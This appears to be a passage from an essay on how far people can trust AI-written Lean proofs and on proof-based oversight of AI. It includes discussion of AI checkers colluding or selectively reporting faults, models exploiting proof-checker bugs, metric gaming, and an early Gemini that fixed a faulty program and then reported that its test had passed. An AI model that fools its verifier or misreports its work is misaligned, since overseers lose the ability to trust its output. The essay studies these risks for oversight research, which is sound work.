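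A pass is weaker evidence that a statement is right when faults are more common among the statements being checked. Before the audit, 22% of the hand-written *Annals* statements had mistakes. If a round trip performed on them as it did on the Lean pairs, about 4% of the statements that passed would still be wrong. Faults can be much more common in AI-written statements. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of research-level mathematics in which the best AI agent's Lean code compiled for 61.8% of the statements but had the right meaning for only 11.2%. With the same judge, more than a third of the statements that passed would be wrong.

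All of these figures concern statements. Jana and colleagues write that there is no reliable way to check whether a formal proof follows the reasoning of a written one, though tools such as HumanLean aim to make the comparison easier. A faithfulness judge is little help to a user who needs the argument as well as the theorem.

### What people manage unaided

People who read formal specifications themselves often do worse than these systems. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule that the robots' plans had to satisfy. For each one, they had to say whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

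On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They did well when the rule guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right when it also allowed losing plans. Siu and colleagues suggest that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. The same mistake is easy to make with `SumOnly`, because it allows a fair split without requiring one.

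People preferred the rules in English to the formulas, but their accuracy was about the same with both. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. These results are a reason for caution about the round trip, which also ends with a person or a model reading English. However, the English in the experiment followed the formula piece by piece, and a well-written description might be easier to judge.

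In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand a logic for describing events over time. In this logic, "red until green" means that a red light stays on until a green one comes on, and that the green one does eventually come on. In one group of 57 students, half overlooked the requirement that the green light come on. Many people also read a rule about the first moment as if it applied at every moment.

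People made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Students got 23% or 24% of their answers wrong, depending on the group, when translating formulas into English, and 47% wrong when translating English into formulas. Researchers who had used the logic before got 15% and 28% wrong. So it makes sense for an AI to draft the formal statement and a person to review it, but the capture-the-flag experiment shows that reviewers are too willing to approve.

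Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications, with examples of what each allows, and asking them to choose one. In the small TiCoder study, a similar approach made developers much better at judging AI-written code. The result may not carry over to theorems, but it is easier to judge whether a split of 100, 0 and 0 is fair than to notice what a formula leaves out.

### If one AI checks another

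One objection to most of these methods is that the checker is also an AI and may have learned the same mistakes as the system it checks. If both systems were acting to mislead the user, the checker could approve whatever it received.

Hiding information from the checker reduces one kind of error. When Amster and colleagues let the describing model see the request, the judge caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements, because the descriptions drifted towards what the person had asked for. LeanTrail similarly hides from its judge whether a proof is complete, so that a finished proof can't make a statement look more faithful. But hiding the request doesn't help when both models misunderstand a Lean convention, and it doesn't prevent a model from being dishonest.

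Using different models helps much more with shared mistakes than asking the same model again. When LeanTrail ran three times, at least 96 of its 98 answers were identical, including most of the wrong ones. Theo has two models each check a statement both blind and directly, and *PaperFormalizer* has models from different companies write and review the Lean code.

Different models can still make the same error, and this also affects the research on judges. GPT-6 Astra drafted the reference answers for the test by Qiu and colleagues, and people reviewed only the cases it was unsure about. The model that came closest to those answers, GPT-6.1 Sol, is from the same company, so part of its lead may be because the two models count the same things as faults. A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. With the structured prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected 101 faulty statements,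 and another AI graded its explanation as matching the reference for 92 of them.

Mechanical tests answer the objection best, because their evidence doesn't depend on who found it. Even if an untrustworthy AI suggests 100, 0 and 0 as a counterexample, the user can check it by adding three numbers. Lean can check `onePays_ok`. Amster and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge missed a quarter of the faults that had been caught by running the specifications on examples.

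A user can confirm a fault that an AI checker reports. If the checker reports no fault, it may have searched badly or not at all, or it may have found one and not reported it. A user can learn more from a report of no fault by asking several systems, and by including a few statements with known faults to see whether the checker reports them. Including known faults gives a good idea of how competent a checker is, but less assurance about one that recognizes the planted faults and reports only those.

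### What an expert or a layperson can do in an hour

An expert with an hour should spend most of it on the definitions. Qiu and colleagues mention a tool, Lean Compass, that finds the ones a reader needs. For the main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion, it narrows 227 connected items to 14. The expert can read these and test them where mistakes tend to occur, such as at zero, one, the empty set, and constants that may depend on too much. An AI can look for a counterexample, a suspiciously short proof, and a contradiction among the hypotheses. These checks could settle the meaning of many theorems, but an hour would not be nearly enough for the classification of finite simple groups, which has 5,600 lines of definitions.

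A layperson can write down, in a few sentences, what the result is supposed to guarantee, including one or two cases they care about. They can then open a new conversation with a model from another company, paste in the formal statement and its definitions with the comments removed, and ask what it guarantees and what it leaves open. They should not mention what they wanted. They can then compare the answer with their own sentences and the first AI's summary, which takes a few minutes.

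The most useful follow-up is to ask for the worst result the statement still allows. For `SumOnly`, the answer is that one person pays for everybody. For `Fair`, it might be that somebody who ordered nothing pays as much as everyone else. The layperson can judge both answers without knowing Lean, and can ask for a revised statement before relying on the program.

When the mathematics is advanced, a layperson can still catch an overclaim or a missing condition, but they can't tell whether a technical definition is right. They can ask whether the statement existed before the proof, whether it uses only definitions from Mathlib, and which specialists have read any other definitions.

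## What kind of knowledge the person ends up with

Suppose the user reads the AI's message that the program splits any bill fairly and that Lean has verified this. Call the claim about the program P, and the formal statement in the Lean file S. Written out, the user's reasoning is:

1. The kernel accepted S.
2. Kernels of this kind are reliable.
3. S says P.
4. The AI told me P.
5. So P.

If "reliable" means that whatever a kernel accepts is true, P follows from premises that don't mention the AI. But a user who hasn't run Lean and can't read it has only the AI's word that the kernel accepted S and that S means P.

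| Premise | What could establish it | What the user usually has |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepted S | Running the check again | The AI's word |
| Kernels of this kind are reliable | Proofs about kernels, comparison with other kernels, a record of use | Lean's reputation |
| S says P | Somebody who understands both | The AI's word |
| The AI told me P | Reading the message | Their own eyes |

### Does relying on a computer make mathematics empirical?

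Philosophers began arguing about the reliability premise after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could check by hand. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024), there were 1,834 cases, and the computer took over a month to check them.

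Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and empirical if it rests on observation, like a temperature read from a thermometer. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the four-colour theorem rests on the extra premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reasoning can't establish that premise, so he concluded that mathematicians know the theorem only empirically. A passage reproduced in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* compares the computer and its program to scientific instruments, whose uncertainty carries over to the result. Tymoczko also compared appealing to a computer with the practice of imaginary Martians who accept theorems because a genius called Simon says he has verified them.

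In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem in Rocq. A sceptic still has to rely on a machine, but can now rely on a small general-purpose kernel instead of a program written for this one problem.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that this reliance need not make the knowledge empirical. He holds that people are entitled to rely on memory in reasoning unless they have a reason to doubt it. A mathematician halfway through a long proof can remember proving a lemma that morning and carry on, without testing their memory or adding a premise about its reliability to the paper. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains, a person can have an entitlement in Burge's sense, unlike a justification, without being able to cite reasons. Burge extends this entitlement to Appel and Haken's computer, which did their own reasoning for them, only faster.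 The argument then needs no premise about the reliability of programs, just as it needs none about memory.

The entitlement depends on knowing what the machine is doing. Burge contrasts the computer with a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. A good track record gives others some reason to believe the genius, but this isn't the same kind of warrant. Duede and Davey compare language models to the genius. They argue that a transparent proof checker solves the problem, because someone who understands it can say at any moment which inference it is checking and by which rule. On their account, people can know a theorem a priori even if an AI found the proof by unknown means and nobody could ever read it.

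This is a good account of Lean's developers. It fits the person with the restaurant bill less well, since they may never have heard of a kernel. Burge's entitlement also lasts only while there is no reason for doubt, and anyone who followed the Lean bugs of 2026 has reason to doubt at least the older versions. Removing that doubt takes evidence, such as a report that repaired kernels accept the same proof. Burge could answer that this evidence only removes a doubt and doesn't become part of the grounds for the theorem. Philosophers still disagree about whether to call such knowledge a priori, though a careful person would run the same checks either way. For example, *computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* rejects Mark McEvoy's similar defence of computer proof as a priori.

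James Fetzer raised a different difficulty in *Program verification* (1988). One can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee what a program running on a computer will do, because that is a physical process. The proof that con-leche is consistent, for example, concerns the algorithm and not the chip that runs it. A letter in reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed for an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that people must address every assumption about the machine somehow, but not necessarily by formal proof. For instance, running the check again on a different computer deals with most hardware faults.

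Fetzer's distinction is sound, so "reliable" in the user's argument can only mean "very rarely wrong", which is enough for nearly every purpose.

### The step into ordinary language

Fetzer was continuing a dispute that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had started nine years earlier in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They describe a proof as a message that gains credibility as mathematicians retell it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. They argue that nobody reads a program verification, so people can believe it only "blindly, as a pure act of faith".

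They also predicted that a verifier would never pass a real program, because real programs are too complex to be free of errors. CompCert and seL4 have since proved them wrong. Readers also sometimes miss errors. One example in their own paper is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem. A kernel would have rejected the proof at once, but it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

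Another of their objections has held up much better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. This objection applies to the premise that S says P, and Kallel and El Louadi, drawing on Fetzer, develop it into a regress. A computer can check that S says P only if somebody first writes a formal version of P. The question is then whether that version says P, and another formal version would raise the same question. The regress can end only when somebody judges that a formal sentence means the same as an ordinary one.

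Kallel and El Louadi's regress argument shows that no formal proof can replace the judgement of whether two texts match. They conclude that the judgement must be human, but this doesn't follow, because an AI can also read the texts and judge whether they match, and people can measure how often it is right. The AI's verdict is still a judgement, though, and a user who accepts it without being able to assess it is taking the AI's word.

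Tanswell and Berg (2025) question whether language models share the concepts of human mathematicians, and argue that AI-written proofs are harder to check than human ones. This hardly matters for the individual steps of a Lean proof, because the kernel applies the same rules regardless of what the model understood. But an AI that has misunderstood "fair" can define it wrongly and then write a correct proof about something else.

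Sometimes P itself is unsettled. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid with flat faces satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8, 12 and 6, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4. DeMillo and Lipton recall that mathematicians argued for another hundred years about which solids the formula was supposed to cover. No formal statement could have matched what Euler meant by a solid, because he had not decided what to do about hollow ones.

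Reading a proof used to provide some protection against such problems. Kallel and El Louadi point out that anyone who followed an argument line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would often notice if the theorem was about the wrong thing. When a machine checks the proof, people no longer need to read it this way, so this incidental check is lost.

### Friedman's objection and the reply to it

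Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes claims that Lean has verified, but in a November 2026 essay for Proofs and Prompts he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He takes his standard from Descartes, who accepted nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. By that standard, Friedman doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

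Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who hears that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a third, and the failed attempt convinces them. Friedman accepts that Lean mechanizes this kind of scepticism, but he finds the resulting certificate an unsatisfying substitute because the person who receives it has not tried to refute anything.

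One reply is that a certificate differs from ordinary testimony because anyone can check it. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) makes this case against a different critic, the astrophysicist Angela Collier, who had joked that nobody could check the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the logic is sound and the checker implements it correctly, any theorem whose proof the checker accepts is true, even if nobody understands the proof.

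The reply identifies a real difference. When a famous mathematician reports having checked a proof, a doubter can ask again but will only get the same person's word. A doubter who distrusts the company behind a Lean proof can download the file and run a kernel that someone else wrote. If the proof passes, the doubter doesn't have to rely on the company's honesty to accept it as valid.

Someone who lets others rerun the check still relies on testimony, but of a better kind, because a false report is easy to expose. For the largest proofs, few people can rerun the check. According to Xena, Buzzard could compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only on a machine that Anthropic provided.

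*Accepted proofs* (2023) takes a position between the two. It proposes that separate verification programs should check one another's output, after which people could treat a verifier as a trusted expert. The verifier would then be an authority, as Friedman says, but its authority would rest on those checks having been made in public.

None of this helps someone who can't read the formal statement. If a reliable friend points to a Hungarian sentence and says it is true, a person who doesn't know Hungarian learns that it is true but not what it says. A user who reruns Lean is in the same position. They could run every available kernel on `naiveSplit_fair`, the theorem about the program that loses cents, and all of them would accept it, but the user would still believe that the program splits any bill fairly. The sunshowers post does require that the Lean code prove the right thing, and for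 the Riemann hypothesis it can cite members of the Lean community who checked, but the owner of a bill-splitting program has no such community.

A rerun can sometimes show such a user that S does not express P. For example, anyone can recheck Lean's proof that a program charging everything to one person satisfies `SumOnly`. But because of the regress, no rerun can establish that S does express P. Friedman's description is therefore right for a user who can't read Lean, but much less convincing for a mathematician who has read the statement and its definitions and then run the check.

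### Whose word to take

Burge thinks that knowledge gained by taking someone's word can still be a priori. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge compares testimony to memory because he thinks both merely preserve a content and pass it on for later use. An AI's summary of a Lean theorem doesn't fit this comparison well, because the AI has to translate the theorem and the user's worry is that the translation may have changed the content. The user is left with evidence about how trustworthy the AI is.

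John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such reliance can be rational. If I have good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe P, then I have good reason to believe P, even if I could never follow the expert's evidence. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If Friedman's standard were the ordinary standard for knowledge, most scientists would not know their own results, and mathematicians would not know the theorems they cite whose proofs they haven't studied. The standard is better understood as an ideal for mathematical practice.

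Hardwig later stressed that an expert must be honest, careful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge, as well as competent. A user seldom has independent evidence that an AI has all these qualities, and a proof that passes the checker is mainly evidence of competence.

Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence about each expert: how well they argue and answer objections, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

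A language model's skill in arguing for a claim is weak evidence that the claim is true, because these models can write fluently in defence of either side. Agreement between experts adds evidence only if they reached their views independently. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, so a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Ten copies of one model that agree on what a Lean theorem means are not much better. An AI company also has an interest in announcing a success, which is a reason to ask someone outside the company.

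Track records are the most useful, because a novice can sometimes judge them without any expertise. Goldman observed that people who know no astronomy can see whether an eclipse arrives at the predicted time. The user with the restaurant bill can try `naiveSplit` on 100 cents and three people, and the missing cent shows that the AI's claim about "any bill" is false. A novice can't test a claim about the Riemann hypothesis this way.

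### Adding up the risks

The five things that have to hold before the user can rely on the program can each fail. If the user ends up with a false belief, at least one of them must have failed. The chance of a false belief is therefore no greater than the chance that at least one fails, and

Pr(at least one fails) ≤ Pr(1st fails) + … + Pr(5th fails).

This is Boole's inequality. It holds whether or not the failures are independent, because adding the separate chances counts every case with a failure at least once, and a case with two failures twice.

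The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any measurement:

| What fails | Illustrative risk | Cases in 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| The check was unsound | 0.01% | 1 |
| S differs from the English statement | 4% | 400 |
| The AI's summary misreports S | 3% | 300 |
| P is not what the user wanted | 5% | 500 |
| The model doesn't fit the world | 2% | 200 |
| Sum | 14.01% | 1,401 |

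With these figures, at most 1,401 of 10,000 such messages leave the user with a false belief. A perfect kernel could prevent at most one of those false beliefs, while halving the risk that S differs from the English statement could prevent up to 200.

Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time when it says a proof passed the check. A user who relies on its word then faces error rates that add up to 15%. Rerunning the check could prevent up to 99 false beliefs in 10,000.

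The true total may be well below the sum, because a faulty statement sometimes accompanies a program that works anyway and because failures can overlap. If one misunderstanding of "fair" caused all 300 faulty summaries, and each came with a faulty statement, the maximum would fall to 1,101. Since every step here has to be right, overlapping failures are better than separate ones if the risk at each step stays the same. Shared mistakes are harmful, though, when one system is supposed to catch another's errors, as with two kernels.

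The risks must also be estimated from the messages that reach users, where weak statements are more common than in the AI's work as a whole. If the source is trying to deceive, the kernel's 0.01% is far too low. The sum also covers only one belief at a time, whereas DeMillo and Lipton worry about a fault in a shared foundation, which could undermine many results at once. That is a good reason to keep improving kernels, even though the improvements make little difference to the typical user.

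### Being sure that P and understanding why

Even a user who has dealt with all these risks may have no idea why P is true. The sunshowers post passes on a useful distinction between a certificate, which a machine can verify, and a proof, which people can comprehend. DeMillo and Lipton complain that a certificate transmits a single bit, verified or not verified.

For many purposes, a person only needs to know whether a result is correct. Someone paying for dinner needs the amounts to be right but doesn't need an explanation. A mathematician who uses the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof needs it to be true. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, notes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) that people already use neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess, though nobody can find the chess insight in the networks' weights.

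Extending a result takes more than knowing it is true. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, five mathematicians published a digested version of the argument the same day. Kallel and El Louadi recount that the five traced its main ideas to earlier work, and that one of them, Will Sawin, later supplied an explicit constant. A bare certificate would have given them little to work with. *Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further and argues that an ordinary proof's value has nothing to do with whether someone could formalize it.

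People also need understanding when something goes wrong. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's thought experiment about a cancer treatment produced by an AI. The treatment has a formal certificate and has passed a large clinical trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a dying patient would gladly take it. Hullman agrees that results matter, but points out that the AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If the treatment then failed, nobody could explain what the original claim had rested on.

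Understanding also contributes to assurance, because someone who understands why a theorem holds is more likely to notice if it is the wrong theorem. A person who follows the proof about `splitBill`, for example, will see who always pays the extra cents and can decide whether that is fair.

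## What this means for overseeing AI systems by asking them for proofs

A badly split bill costs somebody a few cents, but AI systems also write security software and plan scientific work, where a hidden mistake could do far more damage and people often can't judge the result unaided. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems under these conditions. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes the aim for software as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

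Proofs interest researchers because a proof can be very hard to find but still easy to check. A language with 50 symbols has 50ⁿ strings of length n, and a search for a proof may have to consider all of them, while a checker reads only the one it receives. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line Python checker whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

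Checking a proof by machine does not require trusting the AI that wrote it. But someone who relies on an AI's argument in plain words has to wonder whether the AI chose it because it is correct or because it is convincing.

### The proposals

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, want powerful AI to act on the world only through programs and machines that come with proofs of safety. AI would discover the algorithms, write the programs and prove that the programs meet their specifications. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and no AI would write the proof checker. Computer chips would run only programs with valid proofs, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a valid proof.

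They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect the final programs to be ordinary code, which other AI systems might extract from a trained network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automatic tool extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training.

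The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task). Part of their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it holds in every situation those axioms allow. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem only guarantees a violation in some situation that the axioms allow. For example, if an engineer's axioms for a bridge set no limit on wind speed, nobody can prove from them that the bridge will stand, but it may still stand for centuries because the real wind never gets strong enough to bring it down.

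*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the model. The result can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof of perfect safety.

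The safety specification, world model and verifier each come in several grades. Safety specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties. The highest grade of verifier produces proofs short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think formal proofs don't need to be readable, because people need to understand only the verifier's few hundred lines of code. They are right about the proof, but someone must still understand the specification and the world model.

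Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. The programme therefore dropped its plan to fund specialized AI, since general models would probably soon have most of the same abilities.

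The programme's revised thesis dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, its new director, Ammann, explains that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives as a further reason that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the systems whose owners use it, so open availability badly weakens the original plan.

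ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with topics ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on Android phones. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a further £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for security software with machine-checked proofs. Each team must state its assumptions about attackers, and a separate team will then attack the result. Most of this work now uses AI to write proofs that protect ordinary software, including from attackers who also have AI, instead of using proofs to hold back a powerful AI.

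The most modest proposal is that AI-written software should come with a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, imagined that programmers would then stop looking at the code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. He accepted that translating between English and a formal language could lose subtleties, but thought the risk manageable.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that formal proof spread beyond a few specialist groups with the leading models of late 2025. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is a case study of a fleet of AI agents whose mathematical claims all had to pass a proof-checking kernel. It reports that checking, once an extra burden, had become what made the agents' output usable.

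In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote a large collection of security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with built-in proof tools. The proofs ruled out whole classes of defects but missed other errors, which the team found by running standard test cases, connecting the software to other implementations and reviewing the specifications by hand. The code for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys, had one such error because its formal specification did not match the published standard. The paper names this kind of mismatch as the largest remaining risk.

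### The argument behind them

All four proposals depend on much the same reasoning. If an AI's work comes with an accepted proof, people can safely use it, provided that:

1. the check can't be fooled;
2. people can state the property they want;
3. they can tell that the formal specification states it;
4. the property excludes the harm they fear;
5. the formal model fits the world.

A proof checker is a program, so it can wrongly accept a proof. In 2026, AI models found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of `False`. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, which is true of logic but not of every program that checks proofs. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an agenda for using formal methods to put "AI in a box", lists an AI that hacks its verifier among the flaws in its own approach.

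Defenders can answer that the checker is a small target that stays the same across tasks. Improving a kernel protects every later use of it, and several separately written kernels, some with their own proofs, can check the same file. An overseer who reads AI-written code directly has to start again with each program. So this premise has better support than the other four, although nobody can promise that a far more capable AI won't find another hole.

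Opinions differ widely on which properties people can state formally. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests that a rich enough language could capture most of what people care about, even love. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious about a much simpler case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their life, all of which the world model would have to include. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

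Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI can help by proposing specifications and by finding cases where two candidates disagree. They add that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal objective, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because a company can train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers without ever defining harm. But such training doesn't provide the guarantee that was the reason for preferring proofs.

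A better reply is that a whole system may have a simple property even if its parts don't. For example, nobody can write down exactly which camera images a self-driving car should recognize as showing a pedestrian. Engineers can still specify how far the car must stay from anyone on the road, and prove something about how it behaves when its recognition is uncertain.

Even when people know what they want, they still have to check that the formal statement expresses it, and neither people nor AI judges do this reliably. Making the statement more precise makes the check harder. For example, a theorem about a reactor's control program might treat the program as a mathematical function. If the theorem also has to cover the compiler, the chip and heat flow in the reactor, its statement must describe all of those, and someone has to review the longer statement.

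Ammann makes this a central concern of ARIA's programme. As proofs grow, she writes, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. *The Prover Is the Judge* proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the usual prose. Experts could then review one specification thoroughly, and everyone implementing the standard could use it.

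A reader of *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* objected that better tools only move the problem, because no check inside the formal system can establish that the specification describes the world correctly. The agenda's author agreed. The tools are still useful, since people can learn from a counterexample that a specification is wrong.

A program can obey every rule in its specification and still do damage in a way nobody listed. For example, a program that sends only ordinary, permitted requests to other computers might set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every computer the program might contact. An AI could also do harm through the people who use its work, for instance by giving them a correct design for something they should not build.

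Overseers often replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the two may agree in ordinary conditions but differ once a capable system pursues the measurement. For example, a care robot that must keep the number of recorded injuries at zero could meet that requirement by stopping people from recording injuries.

Supporters of proof-based oversight therefore recommend starting with narrow properties. Their examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain known pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Each blocks one route to harm. This answers the objection by giving up the general conclusion that a system is safe. The proof about the DNA synthesizer shows only that it won't make the pathogens on a particular list, and someone has to keep that list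 up to date.

### Dickson's objections about the physical world

The fifth premise has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues, much as Fetzer did, that proofs apply to systems of symbols. He adds that nobody has produced a formal guarantee of how an engineered system will behave in the physical world.

His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to make sure bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. The tool's guarantee did not cover the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If that share is right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

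Proving safety is harder still in biology. Dickson discusses the proposal for DNA machines that come with a proof of safety, and asks what it would take to prove that a new virus is harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to show its effects. The simulation would also need accurate data about a particular body, and a map of just one millionth of a human brain fills 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

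One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a proposal that few people make. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that can't synthesize *certain* pathogens, which requires checking against a list, not simulating a body. The reply is right about that paper. But Tegmark and Omohundro also describe systems that would produce a biochemical design only if it was provably safe for humans, and Dickson's objection to that claim stands.

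Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer, which is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in the world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, a plan of 1,000 steps is safe at least 99.9% of the time, but if ε is one in a thousand, that guarantee falls to about 37%. The formula is correct, but people have to estimate ε from experience, which is a poor guide if an adversary is looking for situations where the model is wrong.

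They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This doesn't quite follow. To cause harm, an AI needs only one plan to work and can correct its course along the way, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan in advance. The AI's own model might also be too complicated for people to examine.

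Dickson also objects that a proof may be about the wrong object. Someone who buys a machine that comes with a proof of its safety can check the proof with a kernel, but can't easily tell whether the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect its machine at all. The same mismatch can occur with software. When two researchers asked an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, the model corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed. Ammann lists this as an open problem for ARIA, because a regulator who didn't produce a proof needs some reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

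Omohundro has replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify the world as they find it, because they can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible, starting with the computers that AI runs on. Some evidence supports this more limited hope. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered only the software, and the helicopter could still have crashed for many other reasons, but the attackers had to look for another way in. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that a proof still leaves an attacker the gap between the specification and the world to exploit, along with side channels such as timing leaks.

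Dickson is therefore right about the most ambitious claims but too pessimistic about proofs in general. He also predicted that AI would help with proving long before it helped with modelling. Two years of rapid progress in proving fit that prediction, and ARIA's move from energy grids and supply chains towards software suggests that modelling still lags behind.

### Judging statements instead of work

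Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, but many newer systems automate writing it too. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write formal specifications of existing software and then search for violations without human help. *How to solve secure program synthesis* defines its goal as generating a program, a specification of what makes the program secure, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Lahiri observes that in everyday programming, people have gone from writing code to supervising an AI that writes it, and often to merely using whatever it produces.

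If an AI writes the program, the specification, the proof and the summary, the person overseeing it judges a statement about the work, or an AI's account of that statement, rather than the work itself. Miranda welcomes this division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." He adds that it works only if people understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, which takes the careful reading that people are tempted to skip when they use AI.

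How much reviewers gain from a proof depends on the length of the statement being proved and how often they can reuse it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the example of a 25-line specification that reviewers read instead of the whole program. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to examine a specification thoroughly, and AI then writes 1,000 programs that all have to meet it. The expert has spent 36 seconds per program, which is too little time for anyone to review the code itself.

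Now suppose that each of the 1,000 programs needs its own specification, which takes ten hours to examine, for a total of 10,000 hours. If an expert could have reviewed each program directly in twelve hours, the proofs save only a sixth of the reviewing time. They still give more assurance about what the programs do, but they don't solve the problem of too much output for too few reviewers.

| Task for the AI | What people have to judge | Saving in human effort |
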